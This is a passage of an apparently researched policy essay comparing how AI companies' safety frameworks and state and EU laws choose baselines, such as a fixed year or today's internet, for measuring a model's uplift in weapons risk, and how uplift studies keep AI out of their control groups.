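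The 2021 date in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra had met that threshold, and it still linked to the announcement of version 2 as its framework. Anyone planning a study around the 2021 date should check that the current text still includes it.

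### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The Frontier Model Forum also summarised the comparisons its other four members make. None of these comparisons has a fixed date. The survey predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, and the other four members may have changed their wording since.

Meta considers whether a model enables "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve with existing tools and resources, including other frontier models. OpenAI, which drew partly on Meta's framework for its own criteria, uses the same phrase but excludes other frontier models from its baseline. If both companies reported that a model posed no "net new" risk, Meta could mean that a rival's model was already just as helpful, while OpenAI would mean that people could do the same without frontier AI.

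Microsoft considers "the marginal capability uplift" over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Closed models such as ChatGPT are also currently available tools, so they seem to count too. A control group that matches this wording should at least have a good open-weight model, updated whenever a better one comes out.

Amazon looks for a material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". The wording doesn't settle whether chatbots count as existing tools, though most people today would say they do. Two teams testing the same Amazon model could therefore defend different control groups, one with chatbots and one without.

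Google applies the comparison the Forum describes to security levels, which set how closely it guards a model, rather than to the capability threshold. It may adjust the level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of other widely available models that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. This rule doesn't specify what a researcher should give a control group.

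### California, New York and the European Union

Company frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company's choice of baseline has some legal weight. OpenAI uses its governance framework, which includes the 2021 date in Tier 2, both to meet California's requirement and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

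SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It excludes risks from information in a model's output if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model, which is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. A developer can therefore compare its model's output with a textbook or journal article, but not with a rival's chatbot.

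AI search summaries should not count as such a source either, since a foundation model writes them. AI-written web pages are harder to classify because they appear on ordinary public websites, but a foundation model may have written all of the text. As search results fill with such pages, a developer could argue that the information is public, and a regulator could reply that it is public only because of AI.

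The exclusion is also narrower than an uplift comparison because it concerns only information. A model might repeat facts from a textbook and also correct a user's particular mistake. The textbook would cover the facts but not the correction, while an uplift study would measure the effect of both.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. Developers covered by both should still compare the two definitions word for word, because a small difference in an exclusion could change which sources count.

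The EU's Code of Practice describes weapons risk in terms of significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, and OpenAI's governance framework uses much the same words. Claiming that a model lowers a barrier requires some idea of how high the barrier was before, but the description doesn't specify a year for that comparison or settle whether the starting point includes the help people already get from other AI models.

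### A fixed date does not mean "no AI"

| Document and test | Date named | Does AI count as part of the baseline? | Whose AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, lower weapons threshold | 2023 | Unclear | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, both weapons thresholds | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, known weapons | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, novel weapons | 2023, as an example | Yes | Any developer's best models of 2023 |
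| OpenAI, High threshold | 2021 | Only what existed in 2021 | Any developer's, such as GPT-3 |
| OpenAI, "net new" criterion | 2021, as an example | Frontier AI does not | None at the frontier |
| OpenAI, Critical threshold | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, governance framework, Tier 1 | None | Not stated, but search engines now contain it | In effect, the search company's |
| OpenAI, governance framework, Tier 2 | 2021 | Only what existed in 2021 | Any developer's, such as GPT-3 |
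| Meta, in Frontier Model Forum | None | Yes | Other frontier developers' |
| Microsoft, in Frontier Model Forum | None | Yes | Open-weight models, and probably others |
| Amazon, in Frontier Model Forum | None | Unclear | Not stated |
| Google, in Frontier Model Forum, for security levels | None | Yes | Other widely available models |
| California's SB 53, exclusion for public information | None | No | None |
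| EU Code of Practice, description of weapons risk | None | Not stated | Not stated |

Whether a baseline has a fixed date and whether it includes AI are separate choices, though people often treat a fixed-date baseline and a no-AI baseline as the same thing. OpenAI's High threshold uses a fixed-date baseline with almost no generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also uses a fixed date, but its baseline includes GPT-4. California's exclusion sets no date and leaves AI out. Meta's and Microsoft's baselines also have no date, but they include AI.

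Removing every AI tool from the control group's laptops would suit the High threshold fairly well. It would also suit California's exclusion, apart from the problem of AI-written pages. It would be wrong for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which requires the control group to have 2023 models. The measured uplift would then include help that GPT-4 could already have given, so it would probably be too large.

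Even a dated baseline can be vague. "As of 2023" could mean January, when the best-known chatbot was the original ChatGPT, or December, by which time people had GPT-4, Claude 2 and chatbots that could search the web. "The best AI models as of 2023" more naturally refers to the end of the year, but a study team should name the model it has chosen. A 2021 baseline causes less trouble because the available chatbots changed much less that year.

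A baseline of "currently available" tools is even vaguer, because it can shift whenever Google changes the model behind AI Mode, without any change to the policy.

### One test result under five baselines

Suppose a company gives 100 novices its new AI model and internet access, and 40 of them succeed at a harmless task that resembles part of the work in a misuse scenario. The company counts a gain of 20 percentage points as meaningful help. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the 20-point threshold is arbitrary. In 2025 Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for weapons risks. The company in the example also recruits five comparison groups of 100 similar people and gives each group different tools.

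| What the comparison group has | Closest wording | Successes per 100 | Uplift in points | Uplift as a ratio | Over the line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tools of 2021 | OpenAI, High threshold | 10 | 30 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Today's web with all AI removed | California, SB 53 | 12 | 28 | 3.3 | Yes |
| The web and a 2023 model | Anthropic, novel weapons | 16 | 24 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Today's search engine with AI summaries | OpenAI, governance framework, Tier 1 | 24 | 16 | 1.7 | No |
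| Today's web and a rival's latest model | Meta, "net new" outcomes | 37 | 3 | 1.1 | No |

The model's score is the same in every row, but it needs safeguards under the first three baselines and not the last two. A threshold set at a ratio of 2 would give the same result. If the company changed "available in 2021" to "currently available", and its staff read that to include rival models, the uplift would fall from 30 points to 3 without any new testing.

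The table simplifies the real wordings, which also differ in who receives the help and what they are trying to do. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, for instance, concerns well-funded teams rather than novices. The table keeps the people and the task the same to isolate the effect of the baseline, which comparing two real companies' results could not do.

Something similar has happened in practice, although the baseline was only part of it. Anthropic has reported that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet its threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February 2026 wording of the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" such actors, so under that wording the same finding might have meant that the models met the threshold.

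The change made the threshold easier to meet in one respect. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the weapons had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas in version 3.4, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. The newer threshold requires more help from the model but less damage from the weapon, and it adds the 2023 comparison. An outsider cannot tell how much the new baseline contributed to the verdict.

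These revisions also complicate long studies. A team that designed its control group around "2023-level online resources" in late 2025 and had results in March 2026 could have found that the phrase was no longer in the policy. By July, the only 2023 comparison left in the weapons thresholds included that year's best AI models. The team's results would still be useful only if it had recorded which version of the policy it was testing against and exactly which tools the control group had.

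## The case for a fixed date and the case for the current internet

A fixed-date baseline helps show how much AI has added to the risk of an attack since that date. A current baseline helps a company work out how much risk it would prevent by holding back one model. Much of the disagreement about baselines comes from people using one baseline for both purposes.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Their example of a pre-AI baseline is a world with only the technology of 2023. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, had already pointed out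 that a baseline with current AI could include the company's own earlier models or only its competitors'.

An internet-only control group in 2026 sits somewhere between the pre-AI and post-AI baselines that people argue about. Its search results contain AI summaries, but an ordinary results page gives much less help than the best chatbots, so the group doesn't meet Alaga and Chen's definition of post-AI.

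### How small steps add up

The main argument for a fixed date is risk creep. In a hypothetical example, 10% of attempts at some harmful project succeed, each new AI model multiplies the success rate by 1.2, and everyone has agreed that somebody must act once the rate doubles.

| Release | Success rate | Points added by this release | Ratio to the previous state | Ratio to the fixed start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
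| None yet | 10.0% | | | |
| 1 | 12.0% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 14.4% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 17.3% | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 20.7% | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 24.9% | 4.1 | 1.2 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 61.9% | 10.3 | 1.2 | 6.19 |

The fourth release triggers action when compared with the fixed start, but no release ever does when compared with the previous state, because that ratio is always 1.2, even when most attempts succeed. If four companies each release one model, every one of them can truthfully report that it raised the success rate by only a fifth.

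Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome, in which each model looks safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "boiling frog" dynamic. Raman and colleagues think that using existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially, since investment is rising and companies release more models each year. The table shows the same pattern, because repeatedly multiplying by a constant produces exponential growth.

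Small steps are also hard to measure. A study would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 17.3% to 20.7% at the usual significance level, compared with about 170 in each group for the rise from 10% to 20.7%. The studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had a median of 110 participants in total. A company that compared each model with the state of the world just before its release would usually find, and could honestly report, no significant uplift.

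Someone who prefers a current baseline could reply that the problem is the trigger. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. That helps a little here. Under a rule of "act when a release adds 10 percentage points", the current baseline would trigger action, but only at the tenth release, when 62% of attempts succeed. The fixed baseline would still trigger it at the fourth.

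A lower trigger, such as a ratio of 1.15, would catch every release in the table. But a company that released twice as often, with half the improvement each time, would have a ratio of about 1.10 and still pass. This could happen without bad faith, since software companies like frequent updates anyway. With a fixed starting point, the pace of releases makes no difference, because the eighth half-sized release crosses the threshold at the same point as the fourth full-sized one.

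The example assumes that risk keeps growing, which is disputed. Growth can't continue at this rate forever, because the success rate would exceed 100% at the thirteenth release, and it might stall much earlier if practical skill is the real obstacle. If the success rate stalled at 15%, neither baseline would trigger anything, and no trigger would be needed. The table shows only what a moving baseline would miss if risk did keep growing.

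European transport regulation uses a current baseline that doesn't let the accepted risk rise over time. Under its GAMAB principle, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares this principle with marginal risk. AI companies usually allow a small increase in risk, whereas GAMAB allows none. A new train also tends to replace an old one, while a new AI model is added to the models people already have.

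### What holding back one model would prevent

Suppose the first three models in the table are open-weight, so people who have downloaded them can keep using them. The company behind the fourth model has to decide whether to release it. If it holds the model back, the success rate stays at 17.3% and does not return to 10%. The company would prevent a rise of 3.5 points, although the comparison with the fixed start shows a rise of 10.7 points.

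A current baseline is attractive because it describes the decision the company faces. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk to total risk where AI worsens an existing danger rather than creating a new one. Williams and colleagues criticise comparison with competitors but still consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. They add that it is easier to estimate than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence on how often to expect them.

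The Frontier Model Forum also objects to fixed dates because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a better public database raises the success rate from 10% to 15%, and a new model then raises it to 20%. A fixed-date comparison shows a doubling and triggers action on the model, which caused only half of the rise. A supporter of fixed dates can answer that the risk really has doubled and that somebody ought to know. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the model's developer should bear the whole burden.

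A fixed date is not always the more cautious choice, because it can hide added risk when the baseline falls. If better defences cut the success rate from 10% to 5%, and a new model brings it back to 10%, the fixed-date comparison shows no change. Only a comparison with the current baseline shows that the model has doubled the risk and cancelled the benefit of the defences.

A current baseline has its own weakness when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same cancer. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable anyway. Meta's framework is open to the same argument, because a model reaches the critical threshold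 only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally capable models on the same day, neither model would reach the threshold.

### What attackers would use instead

Holding back a model prevents only the harm that people couldn't do with something else, so the amount it prevents depends on what they would use instead. In the previous section's invented example, 40 of 100 people succeeded with a company's new model, 37 with a rival's latest model and 24 with a search engine that shows AI summaries. If everyone who lost access to the new model switched to the rival's, holding it back would prevent 3 successes. If they all went back to search, it would prevent 16. If half switched to the rival's model and half went back to search, it would prevent 9.5.

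Anyone who argues for "the current internet" as a baseline therefore needs to say whether it includes chatbots. An internet-only control group would put the figure at 16, which is right only if attackers don't think of trying another chatbot. Comparing with the best rival model would lower it to 3, but that assumes every attacker finds that model and can use it.

Williams and colleagues examine when a company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without raising the total risk of misuse. Attackers would have to know that the rival's model could help them, and they may not, since a famous model isn't always the most dangerous one. Switching would also have to be easy. It usually is, but moving from a commercial chatbot to an open-weight model that needs its own hardware may not be.

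The two models would also have to be no more useful together than separately, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models have different strengths. If 45 of 100 people in the invented example succeeded with both models, releasing the second would add 8 successes to the 37 achieved with the rival alone, even though people using only the second model would have just 3 more successes than people using only the rival.

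A company would also have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. It often can't be sure of this even for its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had established whether the model needed them. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to underrate them.

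These objections apply mainly to comparison with competitors, and a comparison with plain web pages would avoid most of them. Ordinary search no longer provides that comparison because it now includes AI, and it brings some of the same problems, including uncertainty about exactly how capable that AI is.

### A company acting alone

The Forum also worries that a company that follows a fixed date while its rivals do not could fall behind without making the world safer. Without shared standards, the company might not be able to keep going.

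Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI, a research organisation in London, notes that the earlier policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

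Anthropic overstates the contrast when it describes the old policy as committing it to acceptable absolute risk regardless of what other developers did. Version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Karnofsky (2026), in a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise.

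The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company may achieve little if four others carry on. But every company can make the same argument about the others. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues add that the least responsible company then sets the standard for the whole industry. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

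Clauses of this kind have spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned competitors only in connection with an extreme emergency, and the first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clauses. By April 2025 all three companies had broader provisions. Google DeepMind removed one of its clauses that September but kept another about security. This history shows how easily a competitor's conduct becomes part of the baseline, though not that any company has lowered its safeguards.

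OpenAI has tried to limit the danger. It would relax a safeguard only after rigorously confirming that a rival had released a comparable system without comparable protections. It would also have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, if several companies followed the same rule, each could end up only slightly more protective than the least protective rival.

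Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if the measure is much better than its own and costs no more to implement. It would also delay development of its most capable models if necessary to match competitors that all had strong safety cases. A current baseline does less harm when companies use it to decide how much more safety work to do.

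The competition argument is a reason to be careful about automatic pauses, but a poor reason to stop making the fixed-date comparison. A company acting alone is put at a disadvantage by what it has promised to do about the result, and much less by the measurement itself. Anthropic could test a model against the tools of 2023, publish a large uplift, and still argue that a pause would achieve nothing. Readers would then know how far the risk had risen and could judge that argument for themselves.

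### Which year, and who chose it

A fixed date depends on the judgment of whoever picks it. OpenAI chose 2021 and Anthropic chose 2023, so the companies whose models are being tested also chose the starting points. In the risk-creep example, starting the count one release later, at 12%, would move the trigger to 24%. The fifth release would then be the first to cross it, so the requirement to act would come one release later.

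Moving the date has a larger effect than choosing it badly. Suppose a company reset its starting point after every third release, during routine policy reviews. The ratio would reach 1.73 and then return to 1, and no release would ever trigger action, yet the company could still say it used a fixed date. Anthropic has already dropped its 2023 comparison once and brought it back in a different form. A fixed date needs a rule about who may change it, and after any change the company should keep reporting results against the old date for some time.

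There is also no particular reason to think the risk in 2021 or 2023 was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators of other industries mainly decide how much risk to allow by looking at the risks people already accept in daily life, copying another industry's limit, or weighing costs against benefits. Picking the year before a technology took off uses none of these methods. It provides a starting point for measuring change, but someone still has to decide how much change is too much.

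Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make that decision. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds through deliberation among many groups, including experts from outside AI. Either approach would be better than letting each company choose its own date. A shared date would also let outsiders compare companies, which they can't do when one company counts from 2021 and another from 2023.

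It may be possible to avoid choosing a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without any use of large language models. The researchers estimate it from the frequency of similar past events, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimate how much risk the models add. This removes the argument over which 2023 chatbots count, and nobody has to find people who have never used AI. But large biological attacks are so rare that there is little history to calculate from, so estimates for the worst cases would depend mostly on expert judgement.

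### After a dangerous model is public

Fixed dates work best while companies can still reverse a release. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, as Raman and colleagues point out, but nobody can effectively recall an open-weight model. Suppose an open-weight model raises the success rate to 25% when the fixed limit is 20%. Every later model that is at least as capable will also exceed the limit. Safeguards on those models may prevent further increases, but they can't bring the rate back below 25%.

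From then on, the fixed-date test gives the same result for every serious model, so it can't distinguish a release that adds almost nothing from one that adds a great deal. A company would need a current baseline for that. The danger of a current baseline is that the company could use one careless release to justify all the later ones. Raman and colleagues say a developer should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with its previous open-weight release, which they call a slippery slope.

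The fixed-date result would still be useful, but to governments, who would learn from it that the total risk was above the limit and that safeguards on new models would not be enough. They might then work harder on detection, controls on materials and medical preparedness. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers be prepared to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Such preparation is much harder to start after the model is public.

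### When the developer also supplies the search engine

A baseline that uses the current internet can now include AI, because search engines no longer return only links. If Google tested a new Gemini model against this baseline, the control group could be reading search summaries written by the previous Gemini model, or even by the same one. The measured uplift might then be close to zero no matter how dangerous the model was.

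Any company, including Google, that adds its model to a widely used product raises the current baseline for its next model and for everyone else's, whether or not it intends to. Koessler and colleagues identified this ambiguity, and search engines have made it much more pressing.

One remedy is to leave a company's own AI products out of its current baseline. In the earlier invented example, 12 people succeeded on a web with all AI removed. If Google had made both the new model and the AI summaries, and the web contained no other AI, the uplift would be 40 minus 12, or 28 points. If Anthropic had made an identical model, Google's summaries would stay in Anthropic's baseline and the uplift would be 16 points.

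The figures describe different decisions, even though the result looks unfair to Google. Google could withdraw both its model and its summaries, while Anthropic could withdraw only its model. A measure of what a company could prevent should therefore exclude the company's own products from the baseline, but a comparison of how capable two models are should use the same baseline for both. A company with a search engine would have to report a figure for each purpose, and Microsoft would have a similar problem with Copilot.

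Raman and colleagues describe marginal risk as a comparison with standard tools such as internet searches, and they reject using existing models as the only baseline. Anyone who follows both parts of that advice now has to remove the AI from search or specify an earlier version of search.

### Using both baselines

Both sides' arguments are mostly sound, but they concern different decisions, so it makes sense to use a fixed date to decide whether total risk is acceptable and a current baseline to decide how much risk one release adds.

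Raman and colleagues come closest to recommending this. They would set capability thresholds by comparing people who have AI help with people who do not. For decisions about releasing a particular model, they also see value in comparing it with other available models, as long as that isn't the only comparison. Alaga and Chen ask only that companies state which baseline they use and be more open about what drives the risk.

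Anthropic came closest in practice. According to the Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline under version 2.2 of its policy to assess a model before safeguards, and considered other developers' conduct only when deciding which safeguards to require. Version 3.4 keeps part of this structure but has no single fixed date. It requires Anthropic to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk even if its own contribution is small.

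If Anthropic finds that the industry's total risk is high but justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected its decision. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and what it has done to inform the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and one other officer normally approve the risk report, but if marginal risk plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. These checks are sensible, but everyone who applies them is part of Anthropic's own governance.

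The two baselines can lead to four combinations:

| | The release adds little to what is available now | The release adds a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Total risk since the fixed date is acceptable** | Release it | Release is possible, but little room remains for later models |
| **Total risk since the fixed date is too high** | Disputed | Hold it back or add strong safeguards |

The disputed case matters most because a mature industry with many similar models will often be in it. The fourth release in the risk-creep example is one instance, since it takes the total past the limit but adds only 3.5 points. Anthropic could release it after the extra disclosure and approval, but Raman and colleagues would not accept a comparison with other models as sufficient grounds, least of all for open weights. Using both baselines shows this disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

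Defining "a little" by the room left under the fixed limit would give developers a more definite target than keeping the increase small. After the third release the success rate is 17.3%, which is 2.7 percentage points below the 20% limit. The fourth model would add 3.5 points, so its developer would need safeguards that remove at least 0.7 of those points.

Under that rule, the fourth company would use up all the remaining room and leave none for the fifth, so companies would have a reason to release early. Someone would have to divide the room between them or hold some back, and no single company has the authority to do that. Ziosi and colleagues list tracking accumulated risk across the industry as an open problem, and they name standards bodies and intergovernmental bodies among those who should work on it.

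Until someone takes on that role, companies can at least publish both comparisons and state the year and tools used for each. A low uplift over today's internet would then appear beside the rise since the fixed date, so readers could see when a reassuring result came from a higher baseline. Estimating both in one study is a separate practical problem because it requires more than one comparison group.

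## Keeping AI out of the control group

To measure uplift over a web without AI, researchers need a control group that actually works without AI. Researchers can ask participants not to use AI, remove it from search pages, block it on participants' computers, or replace the live web with saved pages. The table lists these methods from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Search summaries | Chatbot websites | AI in other software | AI-written pages | Phones and home use |
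| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction alone | Partly | If people obey | If people recognise it as AI | Misses | If people obey |
| Google's "Web" results | Stops, once selected | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Query suffix or special search address | Stops, while the trick works | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Browser extension | Stops, until Google changes its page | Stops if it also blocks sites | Misses | Misses | Misses |
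| Study-owned devices with blocking | Stops | Stops known sites | Stops most | Misses | Misses outside sessions |
| Offline collection of pages | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops if the pages are old enough | Misses outside sessions |

Nothing in the table prevents a participant from using a chatbot at home, which is a serious gap in a study that lasts for weeks.

### Instructions and supervision

OpenAI's early 2024 study relied mainly on a written warning to keep its control group from using AI. Today some people would ignore that warning, and others would read an AI summary without meaning to.

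*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an online experiment, estimates that 13% of its unsupervised control group broke the rule against using AI. During the task, 31% of the group left the page, but people also do that for innocent reasons, so the estimate counts only those who showed stronger signs of AI use. There was direct evidence against 6% of the group. Another 7% left the page and had a sudden jump in word count, as large as the jumps among people who used the study's own AI assistant. The estimate was slightly higher for more educated participants (15%) than for less educated ones (11%). The true figure could be higher, because someone who typed out an AI answer slowly by hand might show neither sign.

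*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this kind of contamination is likely in online studies because AI tools are free and easy to access. It recommends logging participants' activity and checking afterwards that the control group did not use AI.

Supervision makes an instruction not to use AI much more effective. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in spring 2025. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, and then took a short test without help. In each time slot, one computer lab allowed AI and another forbade it.

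In the second lab, students read the ban on screen and, from the second time slot onwards, also heard it from a proctor. They put their phones away, and two proctors watched the room and noted violations on a seating chart. The software periodically saved a copy of each essay to catch large blocks of text that appeared all at once, and students answered an exit survey about which AI tools they had used. The computers opened on Google, Wikipedia and the college library.

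About 68% of students in the AI-allowed group used AI, compared with almost none in the control group. The AI-allowed group scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on the test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. About three quarters of that gain remained a week later.

A commercial AI detector labelled 12.8% of the control group's text as AI-generated, which is hard to reconcile with a control group that used no AI. Contractor and Reyes suggest a combination of hidden AI use, false alarms and students who naturally write a bit like a chatbot. AI summaries in Google search could also have contributed. The ban covered "generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude, or other AI assistants", and the main text describes no step to remove the summaries from search. A student who copied a sentence from one might not have thought she was breaking the rule, and a proctor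 would have seen an ordinary Google page on her screen.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) also relied on instructions and observation. The study recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only non-AI resources on the internet. Each participant separately attempted the same harmless, routine three-day procedure with an observer present. The methods section mentions no blocking software.

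On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five controls. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time, and the researchers describe the study as a pilot that was too small for a statistical test. The control group's total after a second attempt is unclear. The paper gives it as three out of five, but also reports that only one more control participant succeeded the second time, which would make two, a difference of 20 percentage points.

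Experts in the pilot also helped participants who got stuck, so that everybody would reach the later steps. That was reasonable in a pilot, but it gave the control group some of the guidance that a model is supposed to provide. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that people without AI could mostly complete the procedure, but they caution against taking this at face value because of the experts' help.

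### Cleaning up the search page

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used Google's "Web" filter to remove AI summaries. The 57 participants were biology novices who worked on eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and did no laboratory work.

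Ten participants from fields such as English and film answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 could program, and most did one coding task each, with or without AI. Control participants had to use the Web filter when searching. The platform that hosted the AI models logged every request, so the researchers would have noticed if a control participant had used a model there.

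They could not rule out AI use elsewhere but thought it unlikely. Most people on the written tasks were staff paid hourly to work on site, with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift of about 12 percentage points, or a ratio of roughly 3.4. The higher headline figure, 4.16 times "more accurate", appears to be an odds ratio. Its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, and multiplying the odds equivalent to 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The 3.4 ratio is therefore the right one to compare with studies that report a ratio of success rates.

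The scores limit how much the controls could have cheated. On a test of virology troubleshooting, controls averaged 5.1% and people with AI averaged 27.7%. If hidden AI use worked as well as permitted use, controls could have used AI on at most about 18% of their answers, even if all their points came from it. The true share was probably much lower, since people also get some answers right by searching and guessing.

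The alternating design has a different weakness. A participant who asks a model about virology on Monday still knows what she learned when she does Tuesday's control task, and no filter can prevent that. Participants could also find answers through ordinary search. A few found the exact questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

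The Web filter still exists in late 2026, but participants have to remember to select it. Researchers can easily detect when they forget by counting the unfiltered searches in the browser history, because a filtered results page has a different address from an ordinary one.

The address of a filtered page contains the code "udm=14", and a researcher can set the browser to add it to every search so that participants go straight to plain links. Some people instead add "-ai" to the query, which asks Google to leave out pages containing that term. This is a worse option for research because participants forget to type it and it can remove useful scientific papers that mention AI. Either workaround could stop working without notice, so a team should run a few test queries every morning and check the results. Using DuckDuckGo's version without AI would avoid the problem, but the control group would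 then get different links from those Google users see.

A date limit helps filter out AI-written pages, which the other methods leave in place. Google lets people search for pages from before a chosen date, and most pages from before late 2022 contain no chatbot text. But the control group would also lose every later paper and tutorial, and search engines sometimes get a page's date wrong.

Browser extensions can delete AI summaries from search results before participants see them. In Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, hardly anyone noticed the deletion. The extension worked in early 2026, but Google has since redesigned parts of the search page, and an extension that looks for a particular piece of page code fails when that code changes. The summaries then reappear, and participants don't report them because they never knew anything was missing. The extension should therefore save a copy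 of each results page so that someone can check. An extension also covers only one browser, and participants who control their own computers can open another.

Methods that are weak alone can work better together. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the control group used Google with its generative AI features disabled in the browser. The researchers also blocked the major AI websites and told students not to look for others. But the students with ChatGPT had no search engine, so the study compares a chatbot with a search engine. An uplift study usually measures what a chatbot adds to search, so both groups need the same search page. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says more generally that the two groups' interfaces should be identical except for the AI.

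### Blocking on the device and the network

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks, three of which together model a demanding virology workflow. Staff gave them safety training but no scientific instruction. Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

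Everyone used the study's laptops and phones. For the control group, device and network firewalls blocked all known tools based on language models, including AI summaries in search engines. Participants could read forums and social media but not post. They also could not use email or messaging, because someone they contacted could consult a chatbot for them. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and monitoring software recorded which applications and websites people used and for how long.

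The blocking had to be detailed because sites that a control group would otherwise be free to use now include AI. Reddit has an AI answer feature, and the social network X has the chatbot Grok. A network filter can usually detect only which site a computer is contacting, so it can block a chatbot that has its own address but can't separate Google's AI summary from the links on the same page. Removing only the summary requires software on the device that can read the page. A blocklist also covers only the tools that somebody has thought of, and new ones appear constantly. A list of permitted sites is safer but cuts off most of the web.

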